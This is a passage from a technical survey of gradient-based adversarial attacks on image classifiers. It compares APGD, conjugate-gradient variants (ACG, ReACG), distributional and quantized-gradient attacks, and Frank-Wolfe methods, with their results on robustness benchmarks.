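An evaluator with the model's weights can keep PGD's gradient and projection and change only the size or direction of each step. Most attacks of this kind still need one gradient evaluation per iteration, so they are easy to compare with PGD using the same number of gradient evaluations. On adversarially trained models, they typically give a robust accuracy at most one or two percentage points below PGD's, and a targeted loss would also find some of the extra errors.

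### What a fixed step gets wrong

Under an L-infinity limit, every PGD step moves each pixel value by α, however close that value already is to its best setting. Suppose the loss peaks when one pixel value has changed by 0.30, and α is 0.25. Starting from 0, the attack alternates between 0.25 and 0.50 and never gets closer than 0.05 to the peak. A step of 1/64 would get much closer, but it needs 19 iterations to get there. If the attack instead starts with a step of 1/4 and repeatedly halves it, each time restarting from the best point so far, it reaches 0.297 by the time the step is 1/64.

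Croce and Hein also fault fixed-step PGD for behaving the same way whether it has 20 iterations left or 1,000, and for not reacting when the loss stops rising.

### Auto-PGD's rules

APGD starts with a step size η of 2ε, the full width of the perturbation set, and repeats the following steps. In these steps, x is the current image, x_prev is the previous image and g is the gradient at x.

1. Take an ordinary PGD step: z = P(x + η·sign(g)).
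2. Add momentum: x_new = P(x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_prev)). The last term repeats a quarter of the previous move.
3. Record the image if its loss is the highest so far.
4. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. After halving, continue from the recorded best image.

With N iterations, the checkpoints are at N·p₁, N·p₂ and so on, rounded up, where p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

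pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

In a 100-iteration run, the step size can be halved at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps between these iterations shrink, so the attack explores with large steps for longer than it refines with small ones. A halving at iteration 99 comes too late to matter, so the smallest possible step is ε/64.

APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

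- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

The condition on the best loss detects loops. An attack that cycles through five points can raise the loss on four steps and lose the entire gain on the fifth, so it keeps passing the 75% test without making progress.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the same 43 models they had used to compare losses. The six versions combined three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The comparison favors PGD, which was run six ways on each model. The table compares APGD's average robust accuracy with the averages already given for the PGD version that was most often the best.

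| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The step rules improve results by 0.8 to 1.9 points, less than half of what PGD gains by switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses. APGD did worse than a fixed step mainly on models with masked gradients, where the best fixed step was 2ε. Large steps can probably jump past misleading local slopes, and APGD loses that advantage when it shrinks the step.

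### Conjugate directions

A better step size does not help if the sign step points the wrong way. Take two pixel changes a and b, each limited to ε, and the loss

L = 0.5(a + b) − 2|a − b|.

The loss has a ridge along a = b and peaks at a = b = ε. When a is larger than b, the gradient is (−1.5, 2.5), so a sign step lowers a and raises b by the same amount. When b is larger, the gradient is (2.5, −1.5), and the sign step does the reverse. Until clipping alters a step, a + b stays constant, so the attack crosses the ridge back and forth without climbing it. Smaller steps only keep it closer to the ridge. APGD's momentum doesn't help, because it repeats earlier moves, which also leave a + b unchanged.

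Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, replaced the gradient with a direction that combines it with the previous direction. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), keeps APGD's step-size rules and drops its momentum term. With s_prev for the previous direction and g_prev for the previous gradient, each iteration computes

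- y = g_prev − g
- β = −(g·y) / (s_prev·y)
- s = g + β·s_prev
- x ← P(x + η·sign(s))

The formula for β comes from the conjugate gradient method, a 1952 algorithm for solving linear equations. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with second-derivative matrix H. The directions s and s_prev are conjugate if s·H·s_prev = 0, which means that moving along s leaves the slope along s_prev unchanged and so does not undo earlier progress. Moving along s_prev changes the gradient by a multiple of H·s_prev, so y is also a multiple of H·s_prev, and the condition is equivalent to s·y = 0. Substituting s = g + β·s_prev and solving for β gives the formula, which requires no second derivatives.

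On the ridge, let s_prev be the first gradient, (−1.5, 2.5), and let g be (2.5, −1.5). Then y = (−4, 4), g·y = −16 and s_prev·y = 16, so β = 1 and the next step follows s = (1, 1), straight up the ridge.

Conjugacy holds only loosely in ACG. The attack moves along the sign of the search direction s and then clips the result, so the gradient change y no longer reflects a move along s_prev itself. The conjugate gradient method reaches the optimum of a quadratic function of n variables in at most n steps if it finds the best step length each time, but this guarantee does not carry over to ACG.

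### Why ACG moves further per step

If a pixel's perturbation is already +ε and its gradient is positive, a gradient step pushes it outside the perturbation set and the projection puts it back. When this happens to most pixels, APGD hardly moves. Yamamura and colleagues found that projection undid more of APGD's movement than of ACG's, and that successive points were further apart with ACG than with APGD.

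Negative values of β probably account for much of this. If β is negative, s includes part of the previous direction, reversed, so a pixel value that has just moved up can move down even though its gradient is still positive. Many implementations of the conjugate gradient method set negative values of β to zero. When Yamamura and colleagues tried this on three CIFAR-10 networks, it changed β in 30% to 41% of iterations. ACG's advantage over APGD disappeared on two of the networks and fell from 6.1 points to 1.0 on the third.

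### ACG's results

ACG and APGD each ran five times for 100 iterations on 64 robust models from RobustBench, using the margin loss. ACG found adversarial examples for more images on 63 of the models, and APGD did better on the other by 0.2 percentage points. ACG's median gain was about 0.4 points, and only six gains were above one point. The largest, 6.1 points, was on a 2020 CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, a method that tries to move the decision boundary farther from each image.

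ACG also needs less computation than APGD. One ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of the models, and the two attacks took nearly the same time per iteration.

On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring wrong class, which the margin loss targets, changed during the attack for 42% of images under ACG and 1.4% under APGD. On average, only ACG succeeded on 0.68% of images, and only APGD succeeded on 0.06%. For 96% of the images where only ACG succeeded, the two attacks ended with different wrong classes.

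A targeted attack deliberately varies the class, so it may find the same errors. The next table shows ACG's success rates, converted to robust accuracy, beside Croce and Hein's figures for APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

| Adversarially trained model | APGD, margin loss | ACG, margin loss | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 50.33% | 44.23% | 41.74% |
| Extra unlabeled data, CIFAR-10 | 60.41% | 59.97% | 59.54% |
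| Pre-training, CIFAR-10 | 56.18% | 55.64% | 54.94% |
| Pre-training, CIFAR-100 | 30.50% | 29.49% | 28.48% |

Targeted APGD reduced accuracy more than ACG did on all nine CIFAR models that both studies tested at the same perturbation limit. It used 900 gradient evaluations per image and ACG used 500, so the comparison does not show that targeted APGD is more efficient. ACG's lead over untargeted APGD is therefore not evidence that ACG finds errors AutoAttack misses.

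Yamamura and colleagues also tested when the conjugate direction matters. On the MMA network, ACG succeeded on 55.77% of images and APGD on 49.67%. An attack that used the conjugate direction only while the step size was 2ε, then switched to the gradient, also reached 55.77%. Using the gradient first and then the conjugate direction gave 50.85%. At least on this model, ACG's advantage over APGD came from its early, large steps.

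### What ReACG changes

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, found that the absolute value of β was below 10 in many iterations but reached about 500 in others. When β is that large, β·s_prev is much larger than the gradient, so the new direction is almost the same as the previous one or its opposite. Their attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), makes two changes.

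- **Smaller β.** If the size of β exceeds the average size of the entries of g/s_prev, ReACG recomputes β from gradients rescaled to length 1. It uses the new value if it is smaller in size.
- **Later checkpoints.** An automated search on five CIFAR-10 networks chose new constants for the checkpoint formula. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at about 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. The step size therefore stays at 2ε for at least 43 iterations instead of 22, which lengthens the phase that mattered most on the MMA network.

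If both gradients have length G, the rescaled β equals the original divided by G. Under the margin loss, multiplying a model's logits by a constant changes G, so it can also change ReACG's path. The DLR loss avoids this problem.

The 2024 study ran each attack once for 100 iterations on 30 models, the ten highest on RobustBench for each of three datasets in October 2023. ReACG left the lowest accuracy on 25 models with the margin loss and 28 with DLR. Yamamura and colleagues summarize its gains as roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points over APGD and 0.1 to 0.4 over ACG. Averaging their results by dataset gives a wider range:

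| Dataset and loss | Gain over APGD | Gain over ACG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, margin | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, DLR | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, margin | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, DLR | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, margin | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, DLR | 1.33 | 0.27 |

The 1.33-point gain on ImageNet partly reflects a weak baseline, since APGD did worse there with DLR than with the margin loss.

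On CIFAR, ReACG did better than ACG with up to about 200 iterations, but ACG was ahead from 400. On ImageNet, ReACG led at every iteration count tested, up to 1,000. APGD did better than ReACG on some models that combine two networks. One of these, for CIFAR-100, kept 40.70% accuracy under APGD and 41.60% under ReACG with the margin loss. ReACG still broke some images there that APGD did not, so accuracy is lower under both attacks together than under either alone.

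### Moving a batch of images together

PGD attacks each image separately. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, instead treat a batch of perturbed test images as particles, a sample that stands in for a whole distribution, and let the images influence one another. For a batch of M images, the stronger of their two versions replaces the gradient for image xᵢ with

vᵢ = ∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) Σⱼ [K(xᵢ, xⱼ)·∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)],

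and then takes a sign step along vᵢ and projects as usual. Here c is a constant, ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ, and K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/h) is a kernel that is larger for more similar images. The kernel's width h depends on the typical distance between images in the batch. The first term in the brackets borrows gradients from similar images. The last one equals (2/h)(xᵢ − xⱼ)·K(xᵢ, xⱼ), which pushes xᵢ away from xⱼ. With c = 0 or a batch of one, the attack reduces to PGD.

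The result for one image therefore depends on which other images share its batch, and reproducing it requires the same batches.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on PGD examples, including the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. The figures are robust accuracy with cross-entropy loss.

| Dataset and ε | Runs per image | PGD | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
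| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | about 92.5% | about 90.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 1 | 71.5% | 67.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 45.09% | 44.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 1 | 14.59% | 14.43% |

The attack clearly helped on the two grayscale datasets, although restarts gave PGD part of the same gain. Square Attack later reduced accuracy further on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gain was 11 images in 10,000, and PGD was slightly ahead with the margin loss. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are too complex and sparse for a batch to represent their distribution well.

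They also report 44.71% on CIFAR-10 after ten restarts but give no PGD result with the same number of restarts. On ImageNet, their attack lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 16.43%, compared with about 70% under a single-step attack. That comparison shows the value of taking many steps, which PGD also does.

### Does the step have to be a sign?

The sign step gives every pixel the same step size, regardless of its gradient's size. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (Liu and Tsang, 2020) preserves some of the differences in gradient size. It divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, multiplies by a whole number b and rounds each entry to the nearest integer, except that entries below 1 in size become +1 or −1. With b = 1 this is the sign step. On the ridge described earlier, b = 5 turns the two gradients into (−3, 5) and (5, −3), which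 together move the attack by (2, 2), up the ridge.

The gains on real networks were small when the attack had enough steps. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five runs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the accuracy in one run on CIFAR-10. The MNIST runs had 200 steps and the others had 100.

| Dataset and ε | Sign steps | Quantized, b = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.56% | 92.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 71.11% | 70.66% |
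| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.31% | 45.32% |

After 20 steps on an adversarially trained MNIST network, quantized gradients with b = 1,000 left 88.89% accuracy and PGD left 94.26%. The step size probably explains much of this gap. Liu and Tsang used a step size of 0.01 for MNIST, so 20 sign steps can change a pixel by at most 0.2, less than the limit of 0.3. Quantized steps can be many times longer. A fair test would have given PGD a larger step size. By 60 steps, PGD had caught up with the 20-step result for quantized gradients.

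Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, describe the sign step as an extreme form of adaptive scaling, because it divides each pixel's gradient g by √(g²). AdaGrad, an optimizer used to train models, divides instead by the square root of the average of g² over all iterations so far. This shortens a pixel's steps when its gradient shrinks. For example, if the gradient is 0.4 three times and then 0.04, the average of the squares is 0.12, and the fourth step is only about 12% as long as a sign step.

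Their own attack, AdaMI, keeps a running total m of past gradients, each divided by the sum of its absolute entries, with older ones counting less. It then scales m by a moving average of m². Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges at the optimal rate on convex problems, but the proof has limited relevance to attacks on neural networks, whose loss generally isn't convex in the required sense. Sign steps never converge on some simple convex examples. Shrinking the sign step over time fixes overshooting like that in the one-pixel example, but it doesn't get an attack up the ridge.

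### Transfer is a different goal

Tao and colleagues' main experimental claim is that AdaMI's adversarial examples transfer better to other models. Robust accuracy depends only on errors in the model under test, so an attack can transfer better without lowering robust accuracy, or the reverse.

A momentum attack, which takes sign steps along accumulated gradients, won a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the models. Zheng and colleagues added projection so that it could take more steps, then compared it with PGD on models whose weights they had. The momentum attack was slightly stronger on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy to 89.29% and PGD reduced it to 89.49%. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST (69.72% vs. 68.54% for PGD) and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (45.86% vs. 45.09%).

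## Frank-Wolfe attacks

Frank-Wolfe attacks need no projection, unlike momentum and conjugate-gradient attacks, which take a step and then project the result back into the perturbation set. At each iteration, they find the point in the set that optimizes a linear approximation of the loss, then move part of the way toward it. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the method in 1956. It is most useful for sets whose projection is slow to compute. Under the usual L-infinity and L2 limits, where projection is fast, the main argument for Frank-Wolfe attacks is that they produce smaller perturbations, which holds on undefended models but largely fails on adversarially trained ones.

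### The linear minimization oracle

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δ. To first order, moving to another allowed perturbation v changes the loss by g·(v − δ). Only g·v depends on v, so the attack looks for the allowed v that maximizes g·v. A linear minimization oracle (LMO) finds this v. Because the LMO minimizes, an attacker who wants to raise the loss passes it −g.

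For the three common limits, the answer follows from a short inequality:

- **L-infinity.** This is the linear problem that FGSM solves, so v = ε·sign(g) and g·v = ε‖g‖₁.
- **L2.** By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, g·v ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂. Equality holds at v = ε·g/‖g‖₂.
- **L1.** Here g·v ≤ maxᵢ|gᵢ| · Σ|vᵢ| ≤ ε·maxᵢ|gᵢ|. Equality holds when v spends the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest gradient, in the direction of its sign, and leaves every other value at zero.

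With gradient g = (3, −4) and ε = 1, the perturbations that most increase the linearized loss are (1, −1) in the ℓ∞ ball, (0.6, −0.8) in the ℓ2 ball and (0, −1) in the ℓ1 ball. They raise it by 7, 5 and 4, respectively.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, give the general solution for an Lp limit with p strictly between 1 and infinity:

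vᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·|gᵢ|^(q/p) / ‖g‖_q^(q/p), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Each Frank-Wolfe step minimizes a linear function over the Lp ball, which has a closed-form solution that takes one pass over the gradient. Projection onto the ball has no such formula for most values of p. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera et al., 2022) lists it as an iterative procedure that needs more computation as the required accuracy increases. For L-infinity and L2, Frank-Wolfe saves no computation per iteration.

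### The algorithm, with and without momentum

Starting from the clean image, each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current perturbation.
2. Update the running average m ← βm + (1 − β)g. Without momentum, β = 0 and m is just g.
3. Use the LMO to find the point v of the set that maximizes m·v.
4. Move to δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, for a step size γ between 0 and 1.

The new δ lies on the line between two points of a convex set, so it stays in the set. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (Pokutta, 2023) uses the standard schedule γ = 2/(t + 2), which gives 1, 2/3 and 1/2 for t = 0, 1 and 2. Under an L-infinity limit, the first step is FGSM.

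Written out for L-infinity, step 4 becomes

δ ← δ + γε·sign(m) − γδ.

Under an L∞ constraint, the Frank-Wolfe update is a PGD step of size γε that pulls the image back toward the clean image instead of clipping. With the standard schedule and no momentum, the perturbation after K iterations is a weighted average of the corners returned by the linear minimization oracle (LMO), where the corner from iteration t has weight 2(t + 1)/(K(K + 1)). The perturbation of a pixel value therefore reaches ±ε only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout, and it ends nearer zero if the sign kept changing.

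### The Frank-Wolfe gap and the convergence guarantee

The Frank-Wolfe gap at δ is the largest first-order increase in the loss that any point of the set offers:

G(δ) = max over v in S of g·(v − δ).

The LMO already computes the maximizing v, so the Frank-Wolfe gap needs no extra gradient evaluations. Under an L-infinity limit, it equals Σ |gᵢ|(ε − δᵢ·sign(gᵢ)), so each pixel value contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it can still move in the direction that raises the loss. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at stationary points, where no allowed direction raises the loss to first order. A stationary point need not be a good maximum; for example, the gap is zero everywhere for a model whose gradients round to zero.

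Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, proved a rate at which the gap shrinks when the loss has no convenient shape. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. Under that assumption there is a constant C, no larger than the smoothness constant times the squared diameter of the set, for which a step of size γ raises the loss by at least

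γG − γ²C/2.

If G is at most C, the best choice is γ = G/C, and the gain is then at least G²/(2C). The total gain over T steps can't exceed h, the distance between the starting loss and the highest loss in the set. The smallest gap seen along the way therefore satisfies

G_min ≤ √(2hC/T).

This guarantee is O(1/√T), so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. Projected gradient methods have the same rate for a slightly different measure of stationarity, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either method.

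*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) extended the guarantee to the momentum version. Its bound has an extra factor of (3 − β)/(1 − β) under the square root. The bound is about 2.6 times as large with β = 0.9 as with β = 0, so the theorem does not explain the practical benefit of momentum. The result uses a constant step size, and Lacoste-Julien's uses a gap-dependent step or a line search, so neither covers the 2/(t + 2) schedule.

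Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks that break the smoothness assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that batch normalization makes the loss smoother in practice. A kink can keep the attack from reaching the peak, as on the ridge from the previous section, L = 0.5(a + b) − 2|a − b|. The gradients with respect to a and b always have opposite signs, so the LMO returns only (ε, −ε) or (−ε, ε). Starting from the clean image, every iterate has a + b = 0, although the peak is at a = b = ε. The Frank-Wolfe gap never drops below 4ε.

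### Results on undefended models

The 2018 study tested targeted attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 250 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05, where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

| Attack | MNIST success | Iterations | Size | ImageNet success | Iterations | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
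| Momentum FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

Frank-Wolfe did not succeed on any image where PGD failed. It needed fewer iterations than PGD, but momentum FGSM achieved most of the same reduction, needing only 0.2 more iterations than Frank-Wolfe on ImageNet.

Step size and early stopping may explain much of why the ImageNet perturbations are smaller. With a constant step size γ, a pixel value can move at most ε(1 − (1 − γ)^T) in T iterations. For γ = 0.1 and T = 5, this limit is 0.41ε, or 0.020, close to the measured average of 0.019. PGD also produces small perturbations if it takes small steps and stops at its first success.

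Chen and colleagues also built a gradient-free version that estimates the gradient from queries, much as NES does. The next table shows targeted success within 50,000 queries, with the average number of queries over all images in parentheses.

| Attack | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NES estimate with PGD steps | 96.8% (5,349) | 88.0% (26,303) |
| Bandits | 86.1% (8,689) | 72.0% (27,173) |
| Frank-Wolfe, Gaussian directions | 99.9% (1,144) | 98.4% (15,099) |

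Here the success rates do differ, because the query limit stopped many of the baseline runs before they finished. The comparison with NES is more informative because the two attacks estimate gradients in nearly the same way and differ mainly in momentum and the update rule. Square Attack later needed less than a third as many queries as the Frank-Wolfe attack in targeted attacks on the same type of ImageNet network. That comparison is rough because the test images and query limits differ, but it suggests that the Frank-Wolfe method is no longer a strong choice for query-based attacks.

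### The distortion ratio

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts asked whether the small perturbations also appear on robust models. They measured the distortion ratio, which is the L2 length of an L-infinity perturbation divided by ε√d, the largest L2 length the set allows for d pixel values. The ratio is 1 for a perturbation at a corner of the set and about 0.58 for one with entries drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

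Take two pixel values at ε = 8/255, starting from the clean image with step sizes 1 and 2/3. Suppose the gradient signs are (+, +) at the first step and (+, −) at the second. The first step goes to (8, 8)/255. The second gives

(1/3)(8, 8)/255 + (2/3)(8, −8)/255 = (8, −2.67)/255.

This perturbation has length 8.43/255 and the maximum is 11.31/255, so the ratio is 0.745. A PGD step of 2ε would have reached the corner (8, −8)/255, where the ratio is 1. Large PGD steps push the ratio toward 1 on any model, so the ratio is not very informative for PGD.

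For Frank-Wolfe, the ratio depends only on how often the gradient signs change. After two steps, it is

√(1 − (4k/d)·γ(1 − γ)),

where k is the number of sign changes and γ is the second step size. With k = 1, d = 2 and γ = 2/3, this is √(5/9) = 0.745, which agrees with the direct calculation. The formula for more steps is

√(1 − 2 Σ αₗαⱼ(1 − cos βₗⱼ)), summed over pairs of steps l < j,

where αₗ is the weight of the corner from step l in the final average and βₗⱼ is the angle between the sign vectors at steps l and j. Corners all have the same length, and an average of them is shorter unless they coincide.

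Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 networks of three architectures. The perturbations had low distortion ratios on undefended networks, as in the 2018 study, but ratios close to the maximum on networks trained with ten-step PGD. The advantage of low distortion therefore disappears on adversarially trained networks, where robustness evaluations matter most.

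A high ratio means that the gradient signs hardly changed along the path, so the attack ended near the corner that FGSM reaches. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts conclude that extra steps then bring diminishing returns. The remaining gain can still matter for measured accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was about ten points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM.

### Detecting catastrophic overfitting and adapting the training

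Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation than training on PGD examples, but it can produce the masked gradients described earlier. This is called catastrophic overfitting when it happens suddenly, with accuracy against multi-step attacks rising for some epochs and then collapsing. After the collapse, the gradient at the FGSM corner points back toward the image, which produces many sign changes and a low ratio.

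Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at 8/255 for 30 epochs and saw the ratio drop along with accuracy against ten-step PGD. The drop was visible even with a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack, whose ratios were high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust, and had begun to fall by about epoch 23. This attack fooled the network on only 16% of images, so its success rate, unlike the ratio, did not reveal the loss of robustness. Overfitted networks had sign changes in more than 30% of pixel values between the two steps, and robust ones in as few as 10%. With a second step size of 2/3, those shares correspond to ratios of 0.86 and 0.95.

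A low ratio alone does not identify catastrophic overfitting, since undefended networks also have low ratios. During adversarial training, however, detecting a sudden drop in the ratio takes only two gradient evaluations per image.

Their training method, FW-Adapt, uses this signal to set the number of attack steps. In each epoch it measures the average two-step ratio on the first few batches. If the average exceeds a threshold r, the rest of the epoch uses half as many attack steps as the previous epoch; otherwise it uses two more. The networks in the next table all started from the same kind of pretrained model and were trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

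| Training attack | Minutes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 49.8 | 82.31% | 45.38% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 15.3 | 83.42% | 44.12% |
| FGSM with random start | 11.1 | 78.38% | 35.97% |
| FW-Adapt, r = 0.865 | 11.5 | 83.31% | 41.80% |
| FW-Adapt, r = 0.900 | 16.9 | 82.34% | 45.09% |

FW-Adapt is clearly better than single-step training and takes nearly the same time. Its lead over two-step PGD is much smaller, about one point of AutoAttack accuracy, and it takes 10% more time. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly ahead, with 21.99% in 15.3 minutes against 21.64% in 15.1 minutes for FW-Adapt.

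The adaptive method, FW-Adapt, helped more at a perturbation limit of 16/255, where two-step PGD training did badly. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with FW-Adapt for 22.4 minutes kept 29.57% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Two-step PGD training reached 24.76% in 15.2 minutes, and five-step PGD training reached 30.58% in 28.2 minutes.

### Sparse perturbations under an L1 limit

Under an L1 limit, each Frank-Wolfe step adds at most one pixel value to those already changed. Pokutta states the general rule that after t steps, the current point is a weighted average of at most t + 1 extreme points of the set. Each extreme point of an L1 ball changes one value, so ten steps from the clean image change at most ten values. An evaluator can then see which pixels the model is most sensitive to.

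In *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) compared four such attacks and concluded that plain Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy the most on every model. The table shows their results for ten steps on an undefended ResNet-56, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.37%.

| Attack | L1 limit 8/255 | L1 limit 64/255 | Average number of changed values |
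|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.24% | 94.19% | 2,957 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 94.00% | 92.08% | 2.78 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 94.00% | 92.13% | 2.01 |
| Away-step Frank-Wolfe | 94.00% | 92.10% | 2.79 |

These limits are very small. Changing one pixel value by a quarter of its range uses up an L1 limit of 64/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an L1 limit of 12 on CIFAR-10, which is about 48 times as large. Success at the smaller limits is weak evidence of how the attacks would rank at 12.

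The PGD baseline is also weak. It changed nearly all of the 3,072 pixel values by tiny amounts and caused at most 18 images in 10,000 to be misclassified. To first order, spreading an L1 budget of ε evenly raises the loss by ε times the average absolute value of the gradient's entries, while changing only the one pixel value chosen by the linear minimization oracle (LMO) raises it by ε times the largest. On a logistic regression model for MNIST, accuracy under this PGD attack at the smallest perturbation limit was 92.69%, one more correct image than the clean accuracy of 92.68%.

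The run times also can't be used to compare the methods. On the ResNet-56, FGSM took 154 milliseconds per image and one step of Frank-Wolfe took 1.3 milliseconds. Both need a single gradient evaluation, so a difference that large must come mostly from the code or how it batched images. On a Vision Transformer, ten steps of PGD took 4.0 seconds and ten steps of Frank-Wolfe took 4.8 seconds.

The Vision Transformer results appear to contain a copying error. For ten-step Frank-Wolfe, Korotkova and Katrutsa list accuracies of 94.0%, 93.62%, 93.09% and 92.08% at the four limits, with 2.78 changed values on average. All five numbers match those for the ResNet-56. The transformer's clean accuracy was 97.28%, and five-step Frank-Wolfe left it at 97.21% or higher, so a drop to 92% after five more steps is not plausible. Without that row, no L1 attack in the comparison lowered the transformer's accuracy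 by more than 0.07 points.

### Away steps

A plain Frank-Wolfe step can only move toward an extreme point of the constraint set. If the best perturbation lies on an edge between two extreme points, the method zigzags toward one and then the other. A bad extreme point chosen in an early step also keeps some weight until later steps dilute it.

Away-step Frank-Wolfe, which Wolfe suggested in 1970, keeps a list of the extreme points whose weighted average is the current point, along with their weights. It can move away from the worst one and drop it when its weight reaches zero. The pairwise version shifts weight from the worst point on the list to the best new one. According to Braun and colleagues, nobody proved until 2015 that away steps shrink the error by a constant factor per iteration on strongly convex problems over sets with flat faces.

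Attacks on neural networks do not meet those conditions. For smooth nonconvex problems, *Avoiding bad steps in Frank Wolfe variants* (2020) lists the same 1/√k rate after k steps for the plain and away-step methods, and *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) also gives a rate of that order for the pairwise version. The ResNet-56 results fit this, since away steps changed accuracy by at most 0.03 points after ten iterations. Away steps are also hard to run on many images at once, because each image has its own list.

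### L1 attacks that respect the pixel range

At an L1 limit of 12, the simple LMO puts all 12 units on one pixel value. That value can move by at most 1 before it leaves the valid range, so clipping discards at least 11/12 of the budget. The LMO should instead maximize over the part of the L1 ball that lies inside the pixel range, where a linear function is also easy to maximize. Each unit of L1 budget used on value i raises the linearized loss by |gᵢ|, so the best plan is to move the value with the largest |gᵢ| to the edge of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. If every value has room to move by 0.5, a budget of 12 changes 24 values.

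*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) applied the same observation to PGD. It showed that earlier L1 versions of PGD were weaker than necessary because they ignored the pixel range, and that the exact projection onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel range is feasible to compute. Its L1 version of APGD lowered the reported L1 robustness of earlier models. Yan and colleagues describe its step as gradient ascent on only the k pixel values with the largest gradients, followed by projection. This makes it a properly sparse PGD baseline, and any claim that a Frank-Wolfe attack finds more L1 errors than PGD should be tested against it. For an ordinary L1 evaluation, the better-tested choice is the L1 version of AutoAttack, which combines this attack with others, including an L1 Square Attack.

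### Limits on both sparsity and size

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) uses Frank-Wolfe to limit both the number of changed pixel values and the size of each change. The perturbation is the entrywise product s × p, where p obeys an L-infinity limit and s is a mask with entries between 0 and 1 that sum to at most k. Each iteration makes two LMO calls. The call for p uses the usual sign formula, and the call for s sets up to k entries to 1, choosing those whose increase would help most. The step size is halved until the objective improves.

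On 5,000 ImageNet images and two undefended networks, SAIF had a much higher targeted success rate than other sparse attacks under tight limits on the perturbation. When attacks could change up to 200 of an image's roughly 268,000 values by any amount, SAIF succeeded on 84.0% of images on Inception v3, and the best other attack succeeded on 18.2%. When they could change up to 2,000 values by at most 10/255 each, the success rates were 44.8% and 30.1%.

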